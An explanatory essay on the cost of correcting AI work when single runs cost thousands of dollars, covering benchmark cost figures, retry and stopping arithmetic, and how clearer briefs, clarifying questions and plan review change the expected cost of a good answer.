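# Correcting AI work when each answer costs thousands of dollars

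## What an expensive answer is and how people correct one

Most answers from an AI system cost a few cents or less, but some now cost thousands of dollars because the system works on one job for days or attempts the same question a thousand times. People supervise AI work mostly by correcting it: they read the answer, say what is wrong and ask again. They developed this habit when answers were cheap, and parts of it no longer make sense when each new attempt costs thousands of dollars.

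A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Using a trained model to produce output is called inference, and providers usually charge for it by the token. The inference cost of an answer is the price of the computing used to produce it, excluding the price of training the model. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explained that the distinction matters to buyers because a company pays for training up front and spreads the bill over all its users, but somebody pays for inference on every use. Buyers can also choose how much inference to use, perhaps a thousand times the normal amount for a deep problem in mathematics and the normal amount for everything else.

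An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the software carries it out. The model then reads the result and proposes the next action. A run is one execution of an AI system on a task, from instruction to final answer, however many model calls it contains. It can be a one-line chat reply or three weeks of unattended programming.

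In the ordinary correction loop, a person writes a brief (the instruction, including its limits and what counts as done), reads the first-shot answer and says what is wrong with it, and the system tries again. Each pass is a round. The brief can be quite vague, because people often find out what they wanted by seeing something they didn't want, and they can correct it in the next round. If an answer costs three cents and takes five minutes to read, the reader's time is nearly the whole cost of a round.

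Now take some invented figures, purely for illustration: a run costs $3,000, a human review of its result costs $400, and 40% of runs succeed. Ten rounds of chat use up thirty cents of computing. Ten full runs cost $30,000, plus $4,000 for the reviews. Computing has become the larger part of the bill, and the first-shot answer is still wrong more often than not. A person who leaves something out of the brief and notices only on reading the result has made a $3,400 mistake. (Some faults need only a small repair instead of a new run, which is one reason to find out exactly what went wrong before paying again.)

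### Runs that cost thousands of dollars

In an early, famous case from December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI asked for tests at two settings, one with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and the other with 1,024. On 100 semi-private puzzles, the system scored 75.7% with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024.

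Dividing the token totals by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. All 1,024 attempts count as a single run because they produced only one answer. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system got from the attempts to that answer.

The cost of that answer is less certain than the published figure suggests. OpenAI had set no price for the preview, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price. The early estimate was about $3,000 per puzzle at the high setting, which *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) still quotes. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of a more expensive model, o1-pro. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's $80 per million tokens, which gives the present figures of $26 per puzzle for 6 samples and $4,560 for 1,024. One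 row of the results, for the public puzzles at the low setting, seems to have kept the March price, which works out to roughly $600 per million tokens. At that rate the 1,024-sample answer would have cost about $34,000. The estimates for the same tokens therefore differ by a factor of more than ten. By comparison, people solved these puzzles for about $5 each.

A more typical expensive run today is a long programming job. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR released MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation, can run the original program with any input to see its output, and can check its own version against a set of visible tests any number of times. The scorers then add tests the agent has never seen, which make up 34% of the total on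 average. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test.

Designers of software benchmarks commonly cap inference at $1 to $10 per task, and runs last minutes or at most hours, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). MirrorCode's budgets are far larger. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, one run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, and the AI worked for 19 days without human intervention. When Epoch AI announced that run, it did not mention whether the finished program passed its tests. The current leaderboard rules allow 10 billion tokens and 7 days per attempt, so the run would have exceeded the time limit.

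In a smaller job reported by Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but failed on one obscure command for editing dates, so they don't count as solved under the benchmark's strict rule.

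Near misses like this are common. Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at launch, 56%, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* notes that models which fail a task typically still pass 90% or more of its tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper as reporting that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. The two accounts disagree about the biggest programs. The Decoder reports that every model failed all the large tasks, while the paper, as Clark quotes it, lists large programs that Opus 4.7 did rebuild. The paper is the better authority. Someone paying by the run would usually waste money by discarding a failed result that is 99% right and buying another full run.

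MirrorCode's results may not generalise, for two reasons. The first is that the target programs are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI's checks suggest that memorisation doesn't dominate the results, but they can't rule it out. The second reason, which matters more for correction, is that an existing program is an almost perfect specification, and running it can settle any disputed point. Few people who commission a $3,000 piece of work have anything comparable to check it against.

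Very long runs do occur elsewhere. Speakers in a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) reported that trials on SWE-Marathon, another long coding benchmark, used 31 million tokens on average and 877 million in the longest case. The o3 preview used about 57 million tokens per puzzle at its high setting.

### Price, wait and size

"Expensive" covers three quantities that tend to grow together: the price of the run, the wait for it, and the amount of material somebody has to review at the end. They are fairly easy to tell apart in the documented cases.

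| Run | Price | Wait | What there is to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | $26 | 1.3 minutes | one small grid |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes | one small grid |
| gotree, rebuilt by Opus 4.7 | $251 | 14 hours | a program with 40-odd commands |
| the 19-day MirrorCode run | $2,600 | 19 days | a large program |

The o3 preview got through about $330 a minute. The 19-day run cost less than $6 an hour.

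The more an answer costs, the fewer attempts a person can afford and the more care is worth taking beforehand. Spending an hour perfecting the instructions for a three-cent answer isn't worthwhile, but an hour that removes a one-in-ten chance of wasting a $3,000 run saves $300 on average.

The longer a run takes, the longer it can be before the person discovers a mistake. A misreading of the brief on the second day of a 19-day run can spoil the remaining 17 days of work, and a first attempt followed by two full corrections would take 57 days even if the computing were free. Buying several runs at once avoids waiting for them one after another, but each run must still be paid for. A long run does give people time to check on it and redirect it, while a 14-minute run gives them little time to do so, however much it costs.

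An answer's size affects whether people can check it by reading it. A person who knows the rule of an ARC puzzle can check a grid at a glance, but 16,000 lines of code need a careful reading, which can cost hundreds of dollars in expert time. The C compiler that a team of Claude agents wrote for about $20,000 in early 2026 is even larger. Reviewing code would cost just as much if the code itself were free. For $3,000 one could buy eleven runs like the gotree one, but someone would then have to review eleven programs.

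### Whether the prices will last

If the price of such runs will soon fall sharply, there is less reason to build a way around it. The evidence on whether it will is conflicting, mostly because researchers are measuring different things.

One group of studies measures the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Roodman and Bye summarise Epoch AI's work on this in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), and Roodman sets it out at length in *The plunging price of thought* (2026). Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science exam, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

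If costs fall 13-fold a year, a $3,000 job will cost about $230 a year later. But Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At those rates, the $3,000 job would cost $40 or about $640 after a year. None of the five benchmarks involves an agent working for days, so applying any of these rates to a long run is a guess, though it may be a decent one.

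The causes of the fall in cost are fairly well understood. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, models that reach the same answer in fewer tokens, and cheaper chips. It estimates that costs fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, and gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 at first, $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. It also says the fall might slow, because models below some size may be too small to be good general agents, and the small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

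The other way to measure is by what people pay to run the best model of the day. Gundlach and colleagues measured both ways, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. A fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the cost of running frontier models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned at greater length. A firm that wants last year's job done again will therefore pay much less for it, but the firms that buy $3,000 runs always give their hardest problem to the strongest model, and they may well pay more.

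Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, is more doubtful about the fall itself. Zhu built a price index for the whole market, adjusted for model capability, and found that the list price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, which is closer to what a buyer of long runs cares about. The task series covers only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's data on the cheapest ways to reach each score, and Zhu accepts that it cannot test the 13-fold figure.

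AI costs can also be compared with the cost of human labour. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the agent completes half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to estimate what agents cost per hour of that human time. Ord read off two points for each model: a sweet spot, where an hour's worth of work is cheapest, and a saturation point, beyond which more spending barely extends the time horizon. At their sweet spots the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, against about $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs were far higher near saturation. GPT-5's rose from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called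 moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially.

Ord acknowledged that the chart included few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high.

The main objection is to Ord's method, which divides the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. Raising the limit lengthens the horizon largely through successes on much longer tasks, so the limit is a poor measure of what a task at the horizon costs. In METR's public data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method uses a limit of more than $10. In successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon, frontier agents cost roughly 3% of what a human would, and that share has not risen as the models improved.

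The reply seems right about the method. Its weakness is that it mostly counts successes, and agents may succeed on the tasks that are cheap. Including failures raises the cost noticeably for some of OpenAI's older reasoning models, but hardly at all for most other models.

For the person in charge of a run, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. At 3% of the human cost, a $3,000 run replaces $100,000 of human work. That is a bargain, but $3,000 is still too much to spend ten times while working out what one meant to ask for. The gotree run is a smaller example. It cost $251, while the human version would cost between $9,600 and $82,000 at Ord's $120 an hour and a 40-hour week. As agents take on longer jobs, the cost of a single run can keep rising even while each hour of work stays cheap.

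The evidence above is about what answers cost. Evidence on how to correct them comes from published accounts of individual long runs, studies of how people review code, and experiments with automatic checkers and with debate between models, nearly all of them on answers that cost very little. A direct test would give reviewers the same tasks at different prices per attempt and measure how many errors got through and the total cost. None of the pricing studies or benchmark reports above does that, so advice about a $3,000 run has to combine findings from cheap answers with arithmetic about expensive ones.

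## Working out how many runs to pay for

With the same invented figures as before, a run costs C = $3,000, an expert's review of its result costs h = $400, and each run has a chance p = 0.4 of producing a good answer. We assume for now that the reviewer always recognises a good answer and that retries are independent, meaning a failed run doesn't change the next one's chances. The buyer keeps paying for runs until one succeeds.

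Call the expected total cost E. The first run and its review cost C + h whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the run fails and the buyer is back at the start, facing E again. So E = (C + h) + (1 − p)E, which rearranges to

E = (C + h)/p = $3,400/0.4 = $8,500.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio without the review fee, and notes that it becomes infinite when a model can't do the task at all. It also counts hiring a human expert as one of the ways to get the answer. A buyer should do the same, since if a reliable person would do the job for $7,000, hiring that person is cheaper.

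The $8,500 is an average. The buyer has a 40% chance of paying only $3,400, and a 22% chance of paying $10,200 for three runs that all fail.

Arize, a company that sells tools for evaluating agents, made this kind of calculation for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects. The leading model cost about $31 a task and met every requirement on 3% of tasks, so Arize put the cost of a fully correct result at roughly $1,000. That figure is right for someone who has many such tasks and doesn't mind which ones come out right. But someone who needs one particular task done might never get a correct result at any price, because 3% is the share of tasks the model got right, and repeating a task it got wrong may not help.

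### When preparation pays

Suppose the buyer can spend r on preparation, such as a clearer brief, and that this raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected cost of a good answer falls from (C + h)/0.4 to (C + h)/0.6, so the preparation is worth buying if

r < (C + h)(1/0.4 − 1/0.6), or about 0.83 × (C + h).

If the preparation costs $600, it saves money overall only when C + h is more than $720, which means a run has to cost more than about $320. At $3,000 a run, the preparation lowers the expected cost from $8,500 to about $5,670, so the buyer saves about $2,200 after paying for it. At $3 a run, it lowers the expected cost by only $336, so the buyer loses $264.

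Even if runs were free, $333 of preparation would pay for itself, because every failed run would still cost $400 to review.

The same increase in the chance of success saves much more money on a job that will probably fail. At $3,000 a run, going from 0.1 to 0.3 saves about $22,700, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 saves about $1,100.

### How good the first answer has to be

Many answers are flawed but still useful. A program might work but handle a few cases badly, and the buyer has to decide whether to keep it or pay for another run. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (1979), solves a general version of this problem. In it, Pandora faces a set of closed boxes, each of which holds a prize of unknown value and costs a fee to open. She opens them one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

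The solution gives each box a reservation price. This is the value of the prize in hand at which the expected improvement from opening the box equals the fee. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once her best prize beats the reservation price of every closed box. Repeated runs from one brief are like identical boxes, a case economists had already solved. Another run is then worthwhile only if the expected improvement over the answer in hand exceeds C + h.

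For example, suppose an answer is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $20,000. If the buyer already has an answer worth z, a new run beats it with probability (20,000 − z)/20,000. When it does, the average improvement is (20,000 − z)/2. Multiplying the two and setting the result equal to the cost of another run gives

(20,000 − z)²/40,000 = C + h.

Solving for z gives the lowest value at which the buyer should keep an answer.

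| | At $3,000 a run | At $3 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value worth keeping | $8,300 | $16,000 |
| Average number of runs | 1.7 | 5 |
| Average value of the answer kept | $14,200 | $18,000 |
| Average spending on runs and reviews | $5,800 | $2,000 |
| Average value minus spending | $8,300 | $16,000 |

The first and last rows match because the bar is exactly what the buyer could expect to gain by starting over.

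An answer worth $10,000 is therefore good enough when runs cost $3,000 and not good enough when they cost $3. People who learned their standards on cheap answers are likely to hold out for too much. At $3,000 a run, a buyer who insisted on an answer worth $16,000 would need five runs on average and spend about $16,900 to get something worth $18,000. Accepting the first answer regardless of quality would leave $6,600 on average, which is far better than the $1,100 left to the perfectionist. (All this is about starting again from scratch, not about small repairs.)

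When an answer is worth either nothing or a fixed amount R, Weitzman's reservation price is R minus the cost per success. In the running example, a run is worth buying only if a good answer is worth more than $8,500.

The rule can also give surprising advice when the options differ, as when a buyer is choosing between two models. Weitzman's example is a firm with two technologies to investigate. One costs 15 and would save either 55 or 100, with equal chances. The other costs 20, takes longer, and has a one in five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The safer technology has the higher average payoff, yet the firm should try the riskier one first. If it succeeds, the firm can stop searching, and if it fails, the firm can still try the safer one. The advantage in expected value is tiny (56.3 against 55.9), so a buyer of runs needn't worry much about getting the order wrong when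 the options are this close.

### All at once or one at a time

A buyer in a hurry could buy three runs at once for $9,000. With more time, the buyer could instead buy up to three runs one at a time and stop at the first success. Both plans have a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of at least one good answer. Under the second plan, the buyer always pays for the first run, pays for the second with probability 0.6 and pays for the third with probability 0.36. The average is 1.96 runs, or $5,880. Both plans need the same number of reviews on average, because the reviewer of a batch can also stop at the first good answer.

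Buying all three runs at once costs $3,120 more than buying them in sequence and saves 0.96 run-lengths on average, which works out to $3,250 for each run-length saved. Hardly anyone should pay that if a run takes 14 minutes, but if it takes 19 days, the price is about $170 a day, which many businesses would gladly pay.

Batches look even worse when answers vary in value. If values are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, a single run leaves $6,600 on average after costs, the best of two leaves slightly less, and the best of three leaves $4,800. Buying runs one at a time using Weitzman's rule leaves $8,300.

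Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, tested the sequential approach on language models. Their version of the rule estimates how good the answers tend to be as they come in, so this doesn't have to be known in advance. It matched the quality of a fixed batch with 15–35% fewer answers. However, they scored each answer automatically and immediately, so their experiment had no expensive reviews or long waits.

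Buying runs one at a time also lets the buyer change the brief after a failed run, which isn't possible when all three start at once. This arithmetic doesn't include that advantage.

### When retries fail together

The 78% figure is correct only if the second and third runs have the same 40% chance of success as the first. In practice, a failed run suggests that the next one is less likely to succeed. The brief may have left out something essential, in which case every run from it will go wrong in the same way, or the task may be too hard for the model.

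Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran what may be the clearest test in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request builds on the code from the previous one, and each agent attempted every chain eight times. On average, a single attempt completed 51% of the chains. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 71% of them, whereas independent attempts would have reached more than 99%. GPT-6 Astra went from 53% with one attempt to 64% with eight, so its eight attempts gave it about the same chance of success as 1.3 independent ones. When its first attempt at a chain failed, at least one of the next seven succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

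These agents had unusually good briefs. Cuadron and Gupta had rewritten each one until models from three families, checking it against the hidden tests, all accepted it. Retries will probably help even less when a buyer's brief omits a requirement.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model fixed the bug in 268 of 449 first attempts, or 60%. A plain retry fixed only 30% of the failures. Giving the model some record of what had gone wrong raised that by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Of the 181 failures, 63 weren't fixed by any of the five kinds of retry. Each retry cost about two cents.

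Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RetryRoute*, found the same thing in image editing: a retry after a failure succeeded only 17–53% as often as a first attempt. They also proved that some drop is unavoidable whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the chance of success varies from task to task, with average p and variance v. After one failure, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

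p − v/(1 − p).

The chance of success falls after a failure because the failure makes it more likely that the job is one of the hard ones. Suppose the model in the running example has an 80% chance on half of all jobs and no chance on the other half, which averages to 40%. The variance across jobs is 0.16, so after one failure the chance falls to 0.4 − 0.16/0.6, or about 13%. That is a third of the original chance, well within the range Cui and colleagues measured.

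Dividing $3,400 by the second run's 13% chance of success gives $25,500, so a good answer would have to be worth that much to justify the run. A buyer who values a good answer at $20,000 should pay for one run and, if it fails, stop or change something. Three runs would produce a success only 50% of the time instead of 78%, and the second and third together would add less than ten percentage points for $6,000.

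As a rough shortcut for such cases, *UpSkill* (2026) treats k attempts whose outcomes have correlation ρ as worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent attempts. In the mixture above, ρ is two thirds, so three runs are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

Retries sometimes help more than this. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each of 507 business tasks twenty times. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, passed 52% of single attempts but 89% of the tasks at least once, so most of its failures were partly bad luck. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times. Its chance of success was close to 100% on nearly half of the tasks, and its average is a poor guide to any particular task.

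*Bank-World* (2026) shows a similar contrast on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each. Claude Opus failed every attempt on 8 tasks, passed every attempt on 6 and had mixed results on the other 11, while Gemini had mixed results on 19. A buyer can't tell from an average success rate how often a model's results will vary between attempts at the same task.

After a failure, the buyer should usually change something before paying again, and one option is to use a different model. In Cui and colleagues' tests, one image model passed 67% of edits on the first try but only 15% when it retried the edits it had just failed. Another model succeeded on 45% of those failed edits. If the same percentages held for expensive runs, a $3,000 retry with the first model would cost about $22,700 per success, while a different model at $6,000 a run would cost about $14,200. The more expensive model would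 be the better buy for the retry, but the worse choice for the first attempt if it did no better than the first model on fresh tasks.

Shared failures can also make preparation more valuable. If retries rarely help, the buyer effectively has one attempt, so raising its probability of success by 20 percentage points is worth 20% of the value of a good answer. For an answer worth $20,000, that is $4,000, compared with $2,833 under the retry formula.

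Retrying many times also makes the reviewer's passes less reliable, because each attempt is another chance for a bad answer to get past a fallible checker. In the image tests, a second automatic judge agreed with 84–93% of first-try passes but only 51–75% of passes that came after a failure.

### When nobody knows the chance of success

For a new kind of job, p is an estimate that might come from a handful of similar jobs, and it should fall when a run fails. Suppose the estimate of 0.4 is based on two successes in five earlier runs. After one more failure the record is two in six, so the estimate falls to 33% and the expected cost of a good answer rises to $10,200. A second failure makes the record two in seven and raises the expected cost to $11,900. If the estimate had come from 40 successes in 100 runs, one or two failures would barely change it.

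*Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of ways of learning during the search. In those cases, the buyer can keep using the same rule and update the estimate after every run.

Overestimating p is a more expensive mistake than underestimating it. If the buyer plans for a chance of 0.4 and the true chance is 0.2, a good answer costs $17,000 on average, $8,500 more than planned. If the true chance is 0.6, the buyer saves only about $2,800.

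### Bills that vary

The price of a run is uncertain too. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, gave three models 60 competition mathematics problems, six times each, and counted thinking tokens, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and that providers bill as output. The largest difference between runs of the same problem was 9.7-fold, from GPT-5 Mini, which cost about a cent per problem. On average, the most expensive of the six runs used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the cheapest, and for the larger GPT-5.2 the largest difference was 2.9-fold.

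Long agent runs are a closer comparison. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models attempted 500 real software problems four times each. The most expensive run of a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) also found large differences between runs of the same task. Asking a model to estimate its token use in advance doesn't help much. The models in Bai and colleagues' study consistently underestimated their own use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39. The most expensive runs were no more accurate than those in the middle, and spent more of their effort viewing and editing the same files again.

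Weitzman noted that if costs vary independently of everything else, the searcher can use the average cost in the formulas. But the studies reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found that failed attempts cost more than successful ones, so costs aren't independent of outcomes.

The cost-per-success formula still works if C is the average cost over all runs. Suppose successful runs cost $2,400 and failed ones $3,400, which averages $3,000 when 40% succeed. A buyer can expect 1.5 failures before a success. With a $400 review of each run, the total is 1.5 × $3,800 + $2,800, or $8,500 as before. A buyer who estimated C from successful runs alone would expect to pay $7,000 and would run out of money more often than planned.

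Chance variation in the number of runs affects the total cost far more than chance variation in the cost of each run. Even if every run cost exactly $3,000, the total would have a standard deviation of about $6,600. If the cost of each run also varied by 29%, the average that Chen and colleagues found for repeated queries, the standard deviation would rise only to about $6,700.

### Waiting for lower prices

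The buyer can also postpone the job. If prices for a fixed level of performance fall 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the $3,000 run will cost $300 to $600 in a year. The review will still cost $400, so the expected cost of a good answer will fall from $8,500 to between $1,750 and $2,500.

Most of that saving comes early. The first month of waiting saves about $900 to $1,300, but by the seventh month, another month saves only about $400. The buyer should keep waiting as long as another month saves more than it costs. That means waiting five or six months if delay costs $500 a month, and going ahead now if it costs $2,000 a month.

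Erol and colleagues measured the cost of a correct answer, which is closer to what this buyer needs than a price per token. They found that for hard mathematics problems, this cost roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. That figure is old and comes from short problems, and Zhu found that list prices stopped falling in the first half of 2026, so the buyer has reason not to count on the same decline.

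Waiting could also save money if models improve. If a new model cost the same $3,000 a run but succeeded 80% of the time, the expected cost would halve to $4,250. Neither lower prices nor better models make the expert's time cheaper. Once a run costs less than the $400 review, a quicker way of checking the answer would save more than further price cuts.

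## Preparing the task before the full run

In the running example, spending $600 on preparation saves money because it raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. Whether real preparation helps that much is an empirical question, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others. The job used here is invented, like the prices. Suppose the buyer wants an agent to rewrite an old invoicing program in a modern language, and the $3,000 run takes 24 hours.

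### Writing the brief as a contract

The usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2025), in *Slow AI*, proposed starting a long run with a "run contract", a short card that the user accepts or edits. It gives the expected duration as a range, caps the cost, defines "done" and lists what the system must not do. In one example, a marketing team wants 1,500 versions of a newsletter in five languages. The contract gives an expected duration of six to ten hours, caps the cost at $220, forbids emailing the drafts to customers, and limits the system to the style guides in one folder. After reading it, the team might cut the job to 600 versions, lower the cap to $150 and ask for samples halfway through.

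For the invoicing job, the definition of "done" needs the most thought. The buyer could tell the agent to "produce the same invoices as the old program, to the cent, for all of last year's 40,000 orders." A machine can test this, and the buyer can have the test ready before launch. A vaguer instruction such as "make sure it works" would leave the agent to decide what working means. The forbidden actions would include sending anything to customers and changing the live database.

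Nielsen also argues that the system should usually start work before the user approves the contract, because the user may have turned to something else unless the card appears within about a second. The system should hold off on any step it can't undo, and redo some work if the user changes the contract later. Nielsen accepts wasting some tokens to finish sooner.

Whether that is sensible at $3,000 depends on how quickly the run spends money. Say it spends r dollars an hour, and there is a chance q that the user's changes will make the early work useless. If the user replies after T hours, an early start saves T hours with probability 1 − q and wastes rT dollars with probability q. It is worthwhile if an hour's delay costs the buyer more than

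r × q/(1 − q).

When q is one half, this equals r. The invoicing run costs $125 an hour, so the buyer should start early only if delay costs the business more than $3,000 a day. Most businesses would start the 19-day MirrorCode run early because it costs much less per hour. The o3 preview would have spent $3,000 in nine minutes. The newsletter job costs between $22 and $37 an hour, so the advice suits it fairly well.

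During the wait, the agent can read the old program and draft its questions and a plan. This work costs little and will probably still be useful if the contract changes.

### Asking questions before launch

Buyers can't specify requirements they haven't noticed. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) deal with this by drafting plans with their agents and giving them partial solutions to start from, because agents working entirely alone often fill in missing requirements incorrectly.

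Several groups have measured how such gaps affect performance by deleting details from tasks that agents can do. Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *LHAW* (2026) with 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents work with software tools. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 100% of the tasks with full instructions and 47% with details missing. With details missing but a simulated user to ask questions of, it passed 78%.

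That drop is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose tasks that Opus could do, and half of the edited versions were ones that agents had failed in every trial. A buyer who pays for a single attempt should also expect lower figures. The differences between models are more informative. On edited programming tasks, GPT-5.2's score rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

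Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, found the same reluctance. Without an instruction to ask questions, the models nearly always started work without asking any. The researchers had a model shorten 500 descriptions of real software problems, then ran agents on the full version, on the short version, and on the short version with a requirement to ask questions. Asking improved success by up to 74% over the short version, and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance with the full descriptions. Vague descriptions also made runs more expensive. Sonnet 4 explored so much more and tried so many more solutions that the researchers tested it on only 100 of the 500 short versions.

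A later experiment found success rates close to those in the running example. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) reports that an agent solved 43.8% of software problems with full descriptions, 23.7% when details were missing, and 36.8% when it could fill the gaps with answers to an average of three questions. At $3,400 an attempt, a good answer would cost about $7,800 from the full description, $14,300 from the vague one and $9,200 after the questions. Answering the questions would therefore save about $5,000. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from different samples and the formula treats retries as independent.

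A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the purpose, wrote those questions. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions on average and got no better results. Extra questions often failed to help and sometimes hurt, because the answers gave the agent irrelevant information. The most valuable missing details seemed to be error messages, followed by guidance on how to make the change, though the sample was too small to confirm that order. Users can usually say what web address appears in an error message, but they usually can't describe the internal state of a cache.

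Buyers can encourage questions by saying they are available to answer them. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a busy executive or that the user was waiting to answer. The second description raised the number of questions in 300 attempts from 124 to 266, and the gain from asking from 17 to 26 percentage points of the task's requirements. When a run costs $3,000, answering an extra half-question per attempt is very little effort for nine more points.

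They also found that describing a detail vaguely can do more harm than leaving it out. A phrase like "the file" or "an appropriate format" often led the agent to make a confident wrong guess, whereas it sometimes asked a question when the detail was missing entirely. If the buyer hasn't decided how the new invoicing program should handle refunds, "undecided, ask me" is better than "handle refunds appropriately".

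The questions should come before the run or right at its start. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a detail and then supplied it at a fixed point, across more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% | In the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
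| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In Gulati and colleagues' tests, late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, which contradicts their conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row of their results covers only 18 to 28 pairs of task and model, so small differences mean little. The MCP-Atlas tasks were also short, at 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the run" meant after the first action or two. That figure doesn't show that the first two hours of a 24-hour run are safe.

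Agents that could decide when to ask questions chose badly. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Halfway through the invoicing run, the buyer has spent $1,500. These results also weaken the case for starting before approval. A user who changes the goal several hours in may have to restart the run, because the agent may not recover properly from its early work.

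### Reviewing the plan

Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the existing code and writes a plan before changing anything. Correcting the plan costs almost nothing, but people tend to approve plans that seem plausible.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Three of its plans were correct and three were faulty. Depending on the task and the experimental group, only 3–27% of people realised that a faulty plan was not good enough.

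One faulty plan put two currency exchanges into a single step. The system could carry out only one action per step, so the second exchange would never happen. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet between 73% and 89% of people trusted the plan. The agent failed every time when people couldn't edit the plan and succeeded in 10–13% of cases when they could.

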